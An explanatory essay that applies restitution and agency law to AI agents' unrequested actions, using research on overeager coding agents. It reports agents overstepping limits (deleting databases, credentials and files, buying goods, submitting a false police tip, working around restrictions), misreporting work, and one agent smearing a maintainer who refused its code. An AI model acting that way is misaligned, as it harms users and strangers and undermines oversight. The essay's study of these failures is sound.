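# Unrequested benefits from AI: what recipients owe and what they may refuse

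## What counts as an unrequested benefit from an AI

An unrequested benefit is a gain that one party gives another without a request or a contract that covers it. In the textbook example, a neighbour mows a lawn unasked while its owner is on holiday, then sends a bill. The common law usually lets the owner keep the benefit without paying. Philosophers ask a related question about people who benefit from social arrangements they never agreed to.

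AI systems now confer unrequested benefits because many of them act as well as answer. An AI agent is a system that uses tools to take actions, such as editing files, sending messages or buying things. Sometimes an agent takes an unrequested action, meaning one that its instructions neither stated nor implied, and sometimes the result is an improvement. Each such case involves an intervener, who confers the benefit, and a recipient, whose affairs change. With an AI, "intervener" has to cover both the system that acts and the company or person answerable for it, and it is important to distinguish the two.

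The definition excludes presents that the recipient accepts as presents. These are usually unrequested too, but the giver expects no payment and has imposed nothing. The definition also excludes requested services done badly. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes how an Air Canada chatbot told a customer in 2022 that a discount was available when it was not. The airline had offered an enquiry service that gave a wrong answer, which the ordinary law on misleading statements covers.

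Harm with no benefit also falls outside the category. Research on coding agents needs careful reading here because it counts unauthorized actions without measuring whether anyone gained. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are trash, and another holds the only copy of the credentials for a live system. In one run, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five. It had done the tidying, but the extra deletions gave the user nothing. The paper also cites real losses. An agent from the coding company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment task in 2025, and an agent running in the code editor Cursor erased PocketOS's production database and its backup in 2026.

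Their formal definition says that an action *op* is overeager when

*op* ∉ *A*, and *op* either changes something in the system or reads from a sensitive location.

Here *A* is the set of actions that the prompt authorises, explicitly or implicitly, and the sensitive locations, such as the folder that holds a user's login keys, are fixed in advance. The formula has no term for the user's welfare, so an agent that repairs a second bug without being asked satisfies it as fully as one that wipes a database. *SNARE* (2026), a related benchmark, uses a looser version, in which the agent completes the stated task and also performs unauthorised actions. This happened in roughly one task in five, in scenarios built to provoke it. Some unknown share of those actions may have left the user better off. When an agent's action satisfies the formula and also brings the user a gain, that gain is an unrequested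 benefit, even if the action also causes a loss.

### Four kinds of case

The coding examples all belong to one kind, in which an agent does more for its own user than the user asked. The user already has a contract with the AI company, the agent has access to the user's files or accounts, and the user did want something done, so the dispute is only about the extra work.

An AI agent can also act on people who have never dealt with it. In December 2025 the people who run AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents work almost entirely on their own, told the agents to do random acts of kindness. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) records that the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited "appreciation" emails to developers and educators, then turned to writing internal documents about consent-based kindness after the programmers Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum complained. One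 email thanked Rob Pike, a designer of the Go programming language, for his contributions to computing. Hawking's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’* reports Pike's obscene reaction. The software developer Simon Willison, who investigated how the email came about, sympathised with Pike and thought that thank-you notes from AI systems could not possibly feel meaningful.

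A benefit from an AI is unrequested if the recipient did not ask for it, even if someone else did. The operators of AI Village had asked for kindness, but the people who got the emails had not asked for them. An agent can therefore follow its instructions and still intrude on a stranger. If Willison is right, the emails also failed to benefit their recipients and were just a nuisance.

Adding an AI feature to a product that people already have creates a different kind of case. Microsoft added Copilot, its AI assistant, to its Microsoft 365 office subscriptions. According to *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, an announcement by Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, Microsoft told subscribers on automatic renewal that they must accept Copilot at a higher price or cancel. The regulator alleges that this misled about 2.7 million customers because Microsoft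 did not disclose a third option. Neilson (2025), in *Microsoft tricked customers into paying higher for AI, ACCC alleges*, describes that option as keeping the existing plan, without Copilot, at a lower price. The annual Personal plan rose 46%, from A$109 to A$159, and the Family plan rose from A$139 to A$179.

Copilot is a borderline case of an unrequested benefit. A subscriber who knows the options and renews has bought it, and a contract covers it. The agreement is much weaker when the plan renews automatically and the subscriber believes the only alternative is to lose the subscription altogether.

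Finally, AI may change a society in ways that nobody living in it can decline. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) warns of systemic harms from changes in human behaviour, labour practices and social norms as people delegate more economic activity to AI. Gains could spread the same way. If agents make goods cheaper, people who have never used an agent pay less too, and people who preferred the old labour market cannot opt out of the new one. Economists call a benefit a public good when nobody can practically keep others from enjoying it, as with clean air. Such cases often have no single intervener, so it is hard to say whom a recipient would pay or refuse.

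### Who answers for an AI's acts

Unlike the neighbour with the lawnmower, an AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot own things, owe money or go to court. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that the law need not change this, because existing doctrines assign the acts of AI systems to people and companies. American statutes on electronic commerce allow an "electronic agent" to form a contract without a human watching, and the decision to deploy the system supplies the intention that contract law requires. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a company that presents its chatbot as able to make deals will probably have to honour them if the customer reasonably relied on that appearance.

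A broad mandate exposes the principal, the person or company an agent acts for, to more liability. Gervais and Nay ran a hundred simulated negotiations over a software licence, with an AI agent on each side. The agents produced contract terms that were absent from their instructions and also made up budget ceilings. Gervais and Nay think such inventiveness adds to the principal's responsibility rather than excusing it, because the principal chose to delegate the discretion and is usually better placed than the other side to know what the system can do. Air Canada tried a similar excuse when it told a tribunal that it could not be liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives", and it lost.

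Desai and Riedl are warier of the vocabulary of agency, because legal agency requires both sides to consent and software cannot. Agency law also deters misconduct by human agents through the threat of financial loss or prosecution, which does not work on a program. They therefore use agency law to specify which harms to avoid and which goals to meet, and software engineering to achieve this. The disagreement matters less here than it might seem, because under both accounts the AI itself owes and owns nothing. Gervais and Nay note that in several US states an AI system can operate a limited liability company without continuous human oversight, but even there the legal person is the company.

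The obvious candidate for who conferred the benefit is Sage, the nonprofit that built the system, in the case of the AI Village emails, and Microsoft in the case of Copilot. The answer is less clear when the benefit comes from the user's own agent. The doctrines that Gervais and Nay rely on protect outsiders who deal with an agent, and they would treat the agent's acts as the user's. That makes sense when an outside seller wants its money, but not when deciding who conferred the benefit, since users do not intervene in their own affairs. The AI company is the better candidate because it supplies the agent and charges for its work. This is an inference from the doctrines, and a company's terms of service may provide otherwise. Desai and Riedl expect such terms to disclaim perfect operation, as software terms usually do.

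### Authority that nobody stated

This assumes we can tell requested actions from unrequested ones, but the words of an instruction rarely settle which is which. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential American summary of the common law, an agent has authority to do what the principal said and what the agent reasonably understands the principal to want. Authority to do what was left unstated is called implied authority.

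Desai and Riedl illustrate how to judge an agent's authority with an office errand. At 3 p.m. a manager tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, then gets on the phone. The assistant uses FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. The test is whether a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have done this in the same situation. Because the document was urgent and the manager said nothing about cost, Desai and Riedl think the assistant likely had the authority. If so, the manager must reimburse the full $150. In a version that Riedl and Desai (2025) give in *AI Agents and the Law*, the principal sets a $100 limit, and an agent who spends $150 anyway may have to bear the extra $50.

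An agent's implied authority can extend well beyond the words of its instructions. Desai and Riedl cite *Castillo v. Case Farms of Ohio*, a federal case from Texas in which authority to recruit and hire workers for a remote chicken-processing plant included authority to arrange their housing and transport. Implied authority also depends on circumstances. An instruction to buy groceries plausibly implies "at the best cost", but Desai and Riedl point out that an agent shopping just after an outbreak of bird flu has to weigh a high price against coming back without eggs. They mention a real shopping bot that paid $31.43 for a dozen, including taxes and fees.

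An action within implied authority counts as requested, even if it surprises the principal. Qu and colleagues also let a prompt authorise actions "implicitly", so their formula is difficult to apply in the same hard cases as the law. In Kolt's example of a hard case, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, but does not say which platform, which customers or what sort of marketing. The agent has to make a reasonable inference about what the user wants, and under agency law a human agent would sometimes have a duty to ask. But a principal who must answer constant questions gains little from delegating.

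An AI agent's access to an account does not settle whether the user requested what it does there, either. Kolt quotes the fiduciary-law scholar Tamar Frankel, who observed that people in a position of trust may use a power for a narrower range of purposes than they could. AI agents are ordinarily in this position, since a password provided for one job usually gives them the access to do many others.

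### The slow website

In an invented example, a shop owner asks an AI agent why the shop's website is slow. The agent answers, then moves the site to a hosting plan that costs $90 more a month and deletes old logs that cost $250 to rebuild. Sales rise by $400 a month. The extra work adds $60 to the owner's AI bill.

The owner asked *why* the site was slow. A diagnosis plausibly implies reading the site's settings and running some speed tests. It is hard to see how it implies moving to a more expensive hosting plan, and harder to see how it implies deleting records. If the owner had said "make the site faster", the move would at least be arguable, as the FedEx delivery was, but the deletion would still need its own justification.

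The owner may not have gained, because the extra $400 a month is sales, not profit. The new plan covers its $90 monthly price only if the shop keeps more than 22.5 cents of each extra dollar of sales after its other costs. A shop with thinner margins would lose money on the improvement every month. Even if the whole $400 were profit, the owner would only break even in the first month, after the $90, the $60 and the $250, and would gain $310 in each later month. The $60 may also be disputed. If the owner pays by usage, the AI company can say that the contract covers the charge, and the owner can reply that they agreed to pay for work they had ordered.

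What, if anything, does the owner owe for the faster site? May the owner refuse it and go back to the old plan, even though sales are up? What should the agent have done before it changed the hosting or the logs? What must the AI company now put right, given that undoing one change may only require switching plans, while undoing the other takes $250 of work?

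## How often AI agents do more than they were asked

The shop owner's agent is hypothetical, but researchers have measured much the same behavior in real agents. Their results depend heavily on which agent they tested and how they worded the request.

### Tests with a known boundary

To count oversteps, researchers first have to decide where the user's permission ends, which is hard because a request can imply permission for actions it doesn't mention. Qu and colleagues set the limits in advance by building 500 small coding jobs with traps, which are actions the agent could take but the request does not authorise. In the folder-tidying job, deleting the trash counts as success, but deleting the only copy of the credentials sets off a trap. A run counts as overeager if it sets off at least one trap. The researchers check this by applying fixed rules to a log of the agent's actions and to snapshots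 of the files before and after, so no AI model has to guess what the user would have wanted.

A job entered the benchmark only if it could tell careful agents from careless ones. Qu and colleagues scripted three imaginary agents, one cautious, one moderate and one overeager, and worked out the set *T* of traps that each would set off. The job passed if

*T*(cautious) ⊆ *T*(moderate) ⊆ *T*(overeager), and *T*(cautious) ≠ *T*(overeager).

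The overeager script must set off every trap that the cautious one does, and at least one more. It must also be possible to finish the job without setting off any. These rules make comparisons between agents fair, but they exclude ordinary jobs that offer no opportunity to overstep. The resulting rates, like *SNARE*'s rate of one in five, therefore don't measure the chance that an agent will overstep in a typical day's work.

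The main experiment consisted of about 7,500 runs with four products: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenHands. Each product connects a language model to a computer and can work with different models. OpenHands stops to ask before it continues, while the other three go ahead more freely. Three models ran in all four products. The table gives the share of runs in which these models overstepped and the share of jobs that each product completed.

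| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Jobs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

Overstepping rates ranged from 5.4% to 27.7% in the three permissive products, against 0.2% to 4.5% in OpenHands. The choice of model also matters, but less than the choice of product. The rate for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 was 26.6 percentage points higher in Claude Code than in OpenHands, whereas the widest gap between two models in the same product was 15.9 points. A good part of an agent's tendency to overstep therefore comes from a design decision about when it must stop and ask. The user did not make that decision, which strengthens the case for treating the company behind the product as the intervener.

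OpenHands also completed slightly more of its jobs than the others. The comparison may favour it a little, because Qu and colleagues left out OpenHands runs that timed out. Even so, there is no evidence in these numbers that the extra actions helped the agents do what the user asked.

The wording of the request also affected how often agents overstepped. For a separate set of 76 jobs, Qu and colleagues wrote two versions of each prompt, identical except that one included a block of text stating what the user consented to. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 never overstepped when the prompt included the block, but did so in 13 of the 76 jobs (17.1%) when it was left out. With each of the other two models, the rate was 3.9% with the block, and without it the rates were 15.8% and 21.1%.

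Qu and colleagues take this as a warning about test design. If the prompt spells out the limits, the agent only has to check its actions against a list, and the test no longer measures whether it can work out the limits itself. Real users seldom write such a list. Someone who wants a folder tidied does not name the files to keep, so the shorter prompts are probably closer to everyday use.

The jump of 17 points is still larger than users should generally expect. Qu and colleagues picked the 76 jobs by hand. In the main benchmark, where they also varied the style of the prompt, the clutter in the folder and other features, the effect for the same product and model shrank to 2.6 points. The small set was also unstable, with one of its rates changing from 21.1% to 6.6% between two random seeds. The main benchmark was more stable, with rates between 11.4% and 12.8% for Claude Code with GLM-4.6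 over three seeds.

The fixed rules also raise some false alarms. When a person re-marked a sample of 50 runs, the rules had caught every overeager one, but about a quarter of the runs they flagged were not overeager. All the false alarms came from one type of job with a faulty rule, which Qu and colleagues say they can fix.

### Questions that agents treat as instructions

If the agent in the website example went wrong, it did so by treating a question as a request for changes. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested for this. They started from real work because capable models often recognise artificial tests and behave differently in them. They took 100 sessions in which developers had worked with Claude Code from SWE-Chat, a public collection of coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues assembled. They cut each session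 at a natural break and gave the history to a new model to continue. Another AI model, the auditor, played the developer and made up the results of the agent's commands, for at most three exchanges.

The method seems to have produced convincing sessions. Lim and Neo had a judge model compare 90 of the continued sessions with genuine ones and pick the more realistic of each pair. It picked the continued session 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the original sessions, so the artificial ending made little difference. It picked sessions that an auditor had invented from scratch only 29% of the time.

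In one version of the test, the simulated developer only asked questions, such as how to deploy a program or why some code was slow, and never asked for a change. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, edited, created or deleted files in 31 of the 100 sessions. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 15, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one session, the developer asked how feasible a change would be, and DeepSeek answered that it was "fully feasible" and already in place. In another, the developer asked Kimi why it had let a program continue silently after an error. Kimi agreed with the implied criticism, edited three files, and added a change that nobody had mentioned.

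Some of this may not have been overstepping. Before one such edit, Kimi wrote in its reasoning, "This is a question, but it might be inviting a solution". Questions sometimes do. A parent who asks why the front door is open, for example, usually wants somebody to shut it. Under the *Restatement*'s test, an agent that reasonably understood a question this way would have had implied authority to act on it. Lim and Neo made no such allowance and counted any change to a file against the model.

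A human annotator labelled ten of the question-only sessions without seeing the judge model's verdicts, and disagreed with the judge on three. In all three, the agent had changed only comments or documents, not the program's behaviour. Weighting the ten sessions to represent the full set gives the judge a precision of 0.55, meaning that 55% of the sessions it flagged deserved the flag by the annotator's standard. Ten sessions are too few to show that this proportion holds for every model, but if it did, the counts would fall to about 17, 8 and 3.

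Lim and Neo keep the higher counts because, they say, their rule covered every edit and the annotator had misread it. Their counts are the right measure of whether agents stick to answering questions. But the lower counts are probably better for measuring how often agents impose something on a user, because a new comment in a file takes a moment to delete and doesn't change how the program runs.

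Agents also overreach outside experiments. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports two recurring patterns of overreach in 20,574 real coding sessions. Agents treat a question or a request for an explanation as permission to change the code, and they treat a narrow task as permission to add infrastructure or redesign part of the program.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator to *find* cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. The bot bought a dozen through the delivery service Instacart and charged his card. He got the eggs, so this was an unrequested benefit in the full sense, though an expensive one.

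### What developers object to

Tang and colleagues came closer to measuring unwelcome help, because they counted an episode of trouble only when the developer corrected the agent or pushed back. They used a language model, GPT-5.4, to find possible episodes in the sessions and then, in a second pass, to remove those that the conversation did not support, which left 16,118. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

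In 10.2% of the episodes, the agent went beyond the scope of the request on its own initiative. This amounts to roughly 1,640 cases, or eight per hundred sessions, though a single session can contain several. Developers complained much more often, in 38.3% of the episodes, that the agent had broken an explicit rule. Breaking a rule can also involve doing unrequested work. One developer asked for a minimal database change to let a single column hold empty values, and the agent turned it into a full migration workflow. Tang and colleagues classify this as a broken rule, but the developer also got a lot of work they hadn't asked for.

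The trend is mildly encouraging. Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes per developer message fell, and so did the share of episodes that involved overreach. The share that involved broken rules grew.

In 90.5% of episodes of all kinds, the developer lost only time and some trust in the agent. Tang and colleagues found just 11 episodes with damage that was hard to reverse, such as an agent deleting work the developer had not yet saved to the project's history. But they do not conclude that the agents are safe. In 91.5% of the cases where the conversation showed how a problem ended, the developer had to push back, so the damage stayed small partly because developers were watching.

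Overreach was also the problem developers were most likely to fix themselves. They did so in 13.3% of the overreach cases with a visible ending, compared with 5.5% across all kinds of episode. Tang and colleagues suggest that clicking an undo button is easier than explaining to the agent what it should put back. Either way, the developer has to notice the extra work, read it and decide what to do with it, so unrequested help can take effort to deal with even when the recipient refuses it and owes nothing for it.

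In rare cases, an agent that does more than it was asked can cause serious damage. Replit's agent destroyed the 1,200 records after the company founder using it had ordered a freeze on all changes, and it later reported that it had deleted the database "without permission". At PocketOS the deletion took about nine seconds, too little time for anybody to step in, and the backup was on the same storage volume as the database. Letting an agent act on its own initiative is risky because the access that lets it fix a second bug unasked may also let it delete the database.

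Wang and colleagues gathered 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures and sorted them into 12 kinds. One kind, "boundary violation", covers agents that did more than the user asked or reached further than the user understood. It appears in 261 incidents, or 38%. The proportion is the same whether the user was involved at every step or let the agent work alone. In one of the closely supervised cases, a student asked an image tool to make her headshot look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes.

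These percentages cover only the cases that reached the databases, and Wang and colleagues decline to use them to estimate how common each failure is in use. Journalists are far more likely to write about a deleted database than about tidy code that nobody requested.

### Actions that reach strangers

The coding studies mostly concern what agents do to their own users' files, but an agent with web access can also affect strangers, as in AI Village. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) discloses that Claude did so while the company was testing and using it. In one of the report's four categories of unintended action, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the cases involved the websites of American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and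 says that it has notified each agency. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026) describes one case in more detail. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through randomly selected web pages, with instructions to make up example tasks for them and carry the tasks out. On one page, from a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, Claude submitted a form saying that it might have information about one of the killings. The tip went to spam, and the police learned of it only on 7 October, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them.

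Like the agents in AI Village, Claude was, on a literal reading, doing what its operator had asked. The police had also invited tips from the public, but Claude's tip was false and only made work for them, since they had to track down a record and write a public statement. Most of the behaviour in Anthropic's report was instead what the company calls "persistence", in which Claude worked around a restriction rather than stopping. All three of Lim and Neo's models also did this at times.

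In another incident that Wang and colleagues describe, an autonomous coding agent built on the agent software OpenClaw offered a code change to a software project. The volunteer who maintained the project was free to refuse it, and did so because an AI had written it. The agent responded by searching for information about him and attacking his reputation in a post that accused him of discriminatory gatekeeping.

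### Whether anyone welcomed the extra work

None of these researchers asked the people affected whether they were glad of what the agent had done, and their study designs tend to leave out pleasant surprises. Qu and colleagues modelled their traps on known kinds of failure, such as exposing personal data or deleting too much, so an agent that repaired a second bug would rarely set one off. Lim and Neo had no person to ask, because the developer in their study was another AI model. Wang and colleagues excluded incidents that involved no actual failure or harm.

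Tang and colleagues came closest to identifying unrequested work that developers welcomed, but they had to discard the episodes that may have included it. The first pass through their sessions produced 29,896 possible episodes, and the second removed 46% of these. One common reason for removal was that GPT-5.4 had classified an agent's conduct as improper although the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction. Some of those developers may have been pleased, while others may not have noticed the change or may have undone it by hand without saying so. Tang and colleagues had good reason to leave these cases out, since a chat log cannot show which it was.

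Some developers are pleased when an agent does more than they asked. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes giving Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 a screenshot of an unwanted scrollbar in his software and telling it to look through the code his program depended on to help find the cause. He then wandered off. When he came back, Claude had opened a browser window on his computer and was navigating to the faulty part of the program. He had not told it to use a browser, and he "watched in fascination" as it carried on.

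Willison also sympathised with Rob Pike over the thank-you email. His two reactions are reasonably consistent, because the agent on his computer was working on a problem he had given it, while Pike had asked for nothing. An enthusiast's blog post is weak evidence about users in general. Still, a method that counts objections would record nothing from a session like his, and a strict enough rule about scope would count the browser window against the model.

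Tang and colleagues cite a finding by Baumann and colleagues that, across 6,000 coding sessions, only 44% of agent-written code survived into the final saved versions of the projects. That figure includes both code that developers had asked for and code that they had not. Measuring the two separately would show how much unrequested work developers keep.

Even that would not show whether the developer wanted the change. They may keep it because they never noticed it, or because removing it would be more trouble than leaving it in. The shop owner might stay on the more expensive hosting plan for the same reasons.

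## Why the law usually denies payment for unrequested benefits

If the shop owner keeps the faster website, they owe nothing for it under the common law's default rule. English judges settled on this rule in nineteenth-century disputes about a river steamer and an insurance policy.

In *Taylor v Laird* (1856), the captain of a steamer on an expedition up the Niger gave up his command partway, helped to work the ship home, and claimed wages for the return journey. The shipowner hadn't known about this work and so couldn't refuse it, and the captain lost that part of his claim. Chief Baron Pollock, one of the judges, compared the work to cleaning someone's shoes unasked: "One cleans another's shoes; what can the other do but put them on?" The owner can't hand back the cleaning without giving up the shoes, so wearing them doesn't show that he agreed to pay. For the same reason, selling through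 the faster website is poor evidence that the shop owner agreed to pay anyone for speeding it up.

In *Falcke v Scottish Imperial Insurance* (1886), a man called Emmanuel paid a large premium on a life insurance policy that would otherwise have lapsed. He mistakenly thought he was the policy's ultimate owner. Falcke, who held the first mortgage on the policy, had not requested the payment, known about it or acquiesced in it. The Court of Appeal refused Emmanuel's claim to a lien, meaning a right to recover his money from the policy. Lord Justice Bowen said, "Liabilities are not to be forced upon people behind their backs". He acknowledged that maritime law rewards people who save ships and cargo, but he would not extend this to things saved on land.

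The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, takes much the same position in section 2 of its *Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment* (2011). Restitution is the branch of law that makes people give back, or pay for, gains they may not justly keep. Under section 2, a gain is not unjust merely because the recipient did not pay for it. Someone who voluntarily provides an unrequested benefit has no claim unless the circumstances justified acting without a contract. A court also may not impose a "forced exchange" on an innocent recipient by making them pay for a benefit they should have been free to refuse.

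The requirement to justify acting without a contract is especially hard for an AI company to meet. A neighbour may be unable to reach a homeowner who is abroad, but an agent can usually message the person it is working for. The website agent could have asked whether the owner wanted a plan that cost $90 more a month, and waited for the answer. The possibility that the owner would have said yes does not justify skipping the question, since the owner might instead have chosen a cheaper plan or asked for a month's trial first.

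### Helping someone who has refused

In common law, an officious intermeddler is a person who confers a benefit without request or justification. The Eleventh Circuit case *Skytruck Company LLC v. Sikorsky Aircraft Corporation* (2012) shows how much such a person can lose. Skytruck was the exclusive American distributor of the M28, an aircraft made in Poland by PZL, until Sikorsky and PZL ended the arrangement in March 2005. More than a year later, Sierra Nevada, a company helping the US Air Force buy aircraft, asked Skytruck about the M28. Skytruck claimed that it was still the exclusive distributor. It kept pursuing the customer, and in November 2007 it gave a demonstration with its own aircraft.

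PZL had already told Skytruck twice that year that it had no role for the company. When Skytruck asked for a factory visit on behalf of its customers, PZL and Sikorsky refused again. An Air Force captain then contacted the two companies directly and arranged the visit. It led to sales, and Skytruck wanted a share of the gain.

The federal appeals court, applying Florida law, assumed that Skytruck had brought in business the manufacturers would not otherwise have had, but still awarded it nothing. In the judges' view, Skytruck could not make the manufacturers choose between accepting its intrusion and giving up a profitable sale. This is Pollock's point about the shoes, with much more money at stake. The judges also cited an earlier Florida case about cable television, in which the court worried about a supplier who enhances a service without an agreement on rates and later seeks extra payment.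 Companies that add AI to existing software are in a similar position, except that they usually have a contract with the customer.

The *Skytruck* opinion is unpublished and does not bind later courts. The company's loss may be easier to accept because it was dishonest with its customer, although the judges said they had not needed to rely on that dishonesty.

Nobody in *Knaus v. Dennler*, a 1988 Illinois case, seems to have been dishonest. According to Lexplug's brief of the case, the Knauses bought a lakeside lot that included more than half of an earthen dam. Holes appeared in the dam, and heavy rain made them bigger. The Knauses called a meeting of the lakefront owners, who could not agree on repairs. Some refused to sign a cost-sharing agreement. The Smedleys, who owned the rest of the dam, told the excavator to keep off their land. The Knauses went ahead with the repairs anyway, then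 sued their neighbours for a share of the bill.

The Knauses recovered nothing. The appeals court held that the neighbours had not voluntarily accepted the benefit, since all of them had refused to pay and some had opposed the work. The Knauses also had to pay the Smedleys $130 plus costs because their excavator had crossed onto the Smedleys' property. An agent that improves a stranger's system without permission could likewise leave its company with no right to payment and liable for the unauthorized access.

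The problem with this result is that, if the repair made everyone's lakefront safer, the neighbours got that benefit free by refusing to contribute. The legal scholar Ariel Porat would change outcomes like this by making some recipients pay.

Few users of AI agents have refused a benefit as clearly as PZL or the Smedleys did, but a recipient can owe nothing without having refused. Falcke did not know that Emmanuel was paying the premium, and he still owed nothing.

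An intervener who acted by mistake sometimes has a stronger claim to payment. The rule the Eleventh Circuit applied, from the American Law Institute's first Restatement of restitution, denies payment to a person who acts "without mistake, coercion or request". An AI company could therefore argue that its agent honestly mistook a question for an instruction. This argument is weak if the agent noticed the ambiguity and went ahead anyway, as Kimi did in one of Lim and Neo's tests. A human worker who did that would be knowingly taking a risk, and courts are reluctant to compensate people who do so.

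### What the benefit is worth to the person who gets it

When someone claims restitution for unjust enrichment, English courts ask whether the defendant gained, whether the gain was at the claimant's expense, whether it was unjust, and whether the defendant has a defence. The first question is often hard to answer for unrequested services, because a service can have a market price and still be worth very little to the person who received it.

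Suppose a freelance developer would charge $300 to move the shop's website to a faster plan. The owner might say that they would never have paid $300, or that they preferred the slow site and the cheap plan. Lawyers call this argument subjective devaluation. Courts take it seriously because people are entitled to decide how to spend their own money, and requiring them to pay the market price would take that decision away.

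The shop's accounts may support the owner. If the shop keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar of sales after its other costs, the additional $400 a month brings in $120. The new hosting plan costs $90 a month, leaving $30. The owner has also lost $250 on the deleted logs and may owe $60 for the agent's extra work, and would not recover that $310 until the eleventh month. An owner who was planning to close the shop in the spring would never recover the full amount.

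If subjective devaluation always worked, anybody could enjoy a service and then avoid paying by declaring it worthless. A claimant can defeat it by showing that the defendant asked for the benefit. Without a request, the claimant must show either that the defendant freely accepted the benefit or that no reasonable person could deny its value.

Free acceptance means taking a benefit that one could have rejected, knowing that the other party expected payment. If a homeowner watches a window cleaner clean all the windows, knows that the cleaner will want money and says nothing, the homeowner is in a weak position to complain about the bill. Bowen allowed for this in *Falcke*. He thought that courts would readily infer an agreement to pay if the property's owner had known that the other person was spending money and expecting to get it back.

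The shop owner did not freely accept the move, because the agent had finished it before they found out. Whether their later conduct counts as acceptance is less clear. Suppose the owner reads the agent's report, sees that one click would restore the old plan, and leaves the new one running. They have now accepted the faster hosting for the months ahead and should pay the hosting company for it. But this does not mean they accepted the agent's labour, which was over before they had a choice.

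Willison's case is closer to free acceptance than the shop owner's, because he watched Claude open a browser on his computer and let it continue when he could have stopped it. If he also knew that the extra steps would add to his bill, he would find it hard to object to paying for them. A developer who leaves an agent running overnight has not freely accepted anything it builds, because the developer sees none of the work until morning.

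Even a recipient who watches the work and says nothing may not care about it. Someone might let a window cleaner finish because they don't mind whether the windows are clean and don't want an argument. Silence is better evidence of acceptance when objecting would have been easy and the recipient knew what the work would cost.

The alternative is to show that the benefit was undeniable. Money is the simplest example, and saving someone a necessary expense is nearly as clear. In *Exall v Partridge*, an English case from 1799, a man left his carriage with a coachbuilder, whose landlord seized it over unpaid rent. The man paid the rent to get his carriage back and then recovered the money. The coachbuilder could hardly say the payment was worthless to him, because he owed the rent anyway.

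By this standard the faster website is a doubtful benefit, since its value depends on the shop's profit margin and the owner's plans. The result could be different if the agent had found that the shop was paying twice for the same backup service and had cancelled one subscription, saving a definite sum every month. The owner could then deny the benefit only by showing that the second subscription had a purpose the agent had missed.

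English courts have also treated a benefit as undeniable when the recipient could easily have returned it and chose not to. In *McDonald v Coys of Kensington*, a man bought a Mercedes for £20,290 and, by mistake, also got a personalised number plate worth £15,000. He kept the plate after learning of the mistake, and the court held that he had been enriched because he could easily have returned it.

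This reasoning could matter a great deal for software because a developer can often reverse an agent's edit in seconds, whereas the owner of the shoes in the 1856 example could not return the cleaning. A company could argue that keeping an edit that is so easy to reverse proves its value. This argument is strongest for a single, clearly labelled change. It is weak when the user has to find the change and work out what else depends on it, and it would fail entirely for the shop owner's deleted logs.

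Proving a benefit also answers only the first of the four questions. In 2003 an English court accepted that sewerage services were an undeniable benefit to a householder called Rowe, but the council that supplied them still lost because it had given him no reason to expect a bill. An AI company that saved a customer money would likewise have to explain why it was unjust for the customer to keep the saving, and the company's decision to help would not normally be a sufficient reason.

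### Charges for work the agent did unasked

A company that sells AI agents will seldom need to claim restitution from its own customers, because it has a contract with them. Under section 2 of the *Restatement*, a valid contract settles what the parties owe each other on the matters it covers, so a court does not separately consider unjust enrichment. The shop owner therefore has to show that the contract doesn't cover the $60 charge before arguing that the AI company was an officious intermeddler.

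OpenAI and Anthropic charge developers for using their models by the token, a fragment of text the model reads or writes. Tokens cost the same whether the agent is answering the question or moving the website. The company can therefore argue that the owner agreed to buy processing and that the company supplied it.

The owner can reply that agreeing to a rate is different from placing an order. A passenger who asks a taxi driver to go to the station has agreed to pay what the meter shows. If the driver makes a detour to a restaurant that the passenger might enjoy, the meter records the extra miles accurately, but the passenger never agreed to pay for them. Similarly, an owner who asked why a website was slow agreed to pay only for finding out why.

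The owner has the better argument if the contract only requires customers to pay for their usage. A clause that made the account holder pay for everything an agent does, including work it starts on its own initiative, would favour the company, though a consumer might be able to challenge it as unfair. A clause that limited charges to work done at the customer's direction would favour the owner. A general disclaimer of perfect performance does not obviously favour either side, because warning customers that the agent may do a job badly is different from requiring them to pay for other jobs.

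A spending limit does not resolve the question. If the owner had capped the monthly bill at $100, the $60 might fit under the cap, but the cap would only limit how much the agent could spend, without specifying what to spend it on. Going over a limit is a simpler case, like the FedEx errand with a $100 limit.

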